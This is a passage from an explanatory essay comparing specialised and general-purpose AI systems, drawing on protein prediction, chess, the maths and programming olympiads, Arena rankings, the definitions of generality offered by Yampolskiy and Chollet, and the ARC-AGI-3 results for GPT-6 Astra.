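Even here, the advantage may come from specialised data more than specialised design. A news release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026) describes Makhatadze's comparison of AlphaFold with protein language models, which apply the type of network used in chatbots to protein sequences. He found fewer scientific impossibilities in the language models' results than in AlphaFold's. Neither kind of system did well on proteins containing amino acids that can gain or lose a charge. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that built-in knowledge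 of a subject becomes less useful as computing power grows, but say a system still benefits from concentrating on one subject.

Chess shows the difference between a general *method* and a general *trained system*. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general version of its Go program, taught itself chess from the rules and beat Stockfish, a specialist engine that contained years of human chess knowledge. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and Go but trained a separate network for each game. Stockfish later added its own neural network and returned to the top of computer chess.

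In mathematics, general-purpose language models overtook specialised programs within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's specialised programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems, so its success was partly due to specialised preparation.

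OpenAI made a closer comparison in programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it trained a version of its o1 model specifically for coding contests and added hand-designed strategies. That system scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without those strategies, and it scored about 396, enough for a gold medal. But o3 was also a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality.

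General models still led in coding in October 2026. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first both overall and for coding in the week of 12 October, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The rest of the coding top ten were also general-purpose models. The leaders' scores were close enough to count as ties. Votes also measure which answers people prefer, which may differ from which are correct.

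LeCun accepts that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law. At the February summit in India, he said that language supports reasoning in these subjects and that no robot can yet do what a cat can, the Hindustan Times reported. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he called the industry's language models a "monoculture", powerful in some areas but fundamentally limited. His company is building world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions from cameras and other sensors.

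His paper adds that language models produce answers one piece at a time, so errors accumulate. If each piece has a 1 percent chance of a fatal error, a 500-piece answer has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding one. This calculation assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes. The models that solved olympiad problems wrote long chains of reasoning, so they either make fatal errors much less often or correct many of them.

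Specialising can still help when the specialists are language models. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), software agents bid for the right to work on financial questions. The experimenters added a generalist with all four available tools, expecting it might take over, but agents tuned to narrower problems kept winning auctions. The paper attributes this to the generalist having to fit instructions for every part of the job into a limited prompt. This is evidence for giving an agent narrow instructions, not for training it on narrow data.

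AI companies now sell both kinds of system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on a broad index of AI performance. The same article covers GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, which sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. Google built the first Gemini Robotics model in 2025 by extending its general model Gemini 2.0 to control robots.

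Specialists therefore don't reliably beat generalists. Specialised training seems most valuable when the data are unlike ordinary text and the goal is fixed, as in predicting protein shapes. In mathematics and programming, broad training has done better than we would expect from the paper's argument. The robotics example suggests a more defensible claim, that adapting a general system to a task often makes it better at that task.

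### How general a machine could be

Yampolskiy agrees with LeCun that humans aren't general but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about machines. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. Humans fail this test, so by his definition a human-level machine wouldn't be an AGI, and an AGI would already be a superintelligence.

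Yampolskiy's definition may be impossible to satisfy. Putnam's argument shows that for any program that predicts sequences, there is a computable sequence it never learns. Another program can get that sequence right by printing it, so no program can learn everything that other programs can. Yampolskiy limits his definition to tasks that a machine could learn efficiently, but this may not help, because producing the sequence takes little more work than running the program that fails to learn it.

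He also says that a machine containing many algorithms would escape the no-free-lunch theorems by choosing among them. But the theorems cover that choice too, as Wolpert's example of cross-validation shows. In a structured world, though, a machine with many good specialized algorithms could do well at a very wide range of tasks.

Yampolskiy's list of things that machines can learn and unaided humans can't is more useful than his definition. It includes recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling a person's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the back of the eye. In the 2018 eye study, Ryan Poplin and his colleagues trained a network on images from 284,335 patients. Eye doctors hadn't known that such photographs revealed a patient's sex.

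This comes close to a human version of Chomsky's prime-number maze, since another learner succeeds where people had found nothing. But the doctors had never practised the task. Yampolskiy proposes checking whether a task would take people longer than a 120-year life to learn. Looking at one photograph of each patient for ten seconds would take about 790 hours, so this test doesn't rule out that people could learn the task.

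Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think a machine has to be universal to be general. The companion page to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the progress from Deep Blue to AlphaGo, whose successors also mastered chess and Atari games. It also compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town and could help redesign the streets. Beth has a bias too, since her map is useless in another town, but what she has learned gives her more new abilities.

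Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, that machines have already reached the human level. They don't require a general intelligence to be perfect or to master every task, since no person meets that standard. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language alone isn't enough, and cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A paralysed person couldn't pass that test, so a machine might fail because it lacks a suitable body. It might also fail because it can't learn about kitchens, which would count against its generality.

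Looking for a single human level of ability in machines may be a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect machines to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Such a machine could handle as wide a range of tasks as a person without handling the same ones.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet considers human generality real but limited. He describes a scale that starts with coping with variations within one task, then handling unfamiliar tasks of a related kind. Human generality comes next and covers the tasks within human experience. Beyond that, he allows for a universal intelligence that could handle any task someone might practically tackle in our universe, which is still far less than every possible function. He argues that copying the human mind could be the end point of AI research only if the mind already had this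 universal intelligence, rather than a broad ability suited only to human tasks.

He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, because a system can get a high score on a single task through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

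Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave for the learner to work out. Priors are the relevant knowledge the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.8. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2. The second has the same priors but experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 1. Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

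Goldfeder and his co-authors say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling the result general and to using people as the benchmark.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to put his idea into practice with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. The foundation says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In the 25 games with published records, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the easiest of these games solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did.

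The score depends on how many actions a player needs for each level compared with the median for people who completed it, leaving out those who failed. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Machines' scores also depend heavily on what they can remember between moves. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes, while in the alternative it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

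| Player | Games | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | Public | One attempt | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Keeps its reasoning | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |

The human estimate and the public-game scores come from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which some news reports compared, came from different set-ups, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent. Results from both set-ups are still informative, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

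Astra didn't need a separate specialist for each game, but it built some specialised programs when it could write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the leading entry in a June competition for purpose-built ARC-AGI-3 systems also used a small general language model that writes code. In both cases, a general system did well by producing specialised tools for its task.

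ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of real life. The test also counts only the experience a player gains during a game, while Chollet's formula divides by earlier knowledge as well. A language model starts with an enormous amount of knowledge from its training, and a person brings years of experience, so we can't tell from the number of actions alone which of them makes better use of what it has learned.

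The test can't show how general people are, either, because its designers removed or revised games that people found too hard. If there are short rules that machines learn easily and people can't learn at all, this selection would exclude games based on them. To look for such rules, researchers could generate games from short programs without first checking whether people can solve them, keep the ones that some machine learns quickly, and then give people months to practise.
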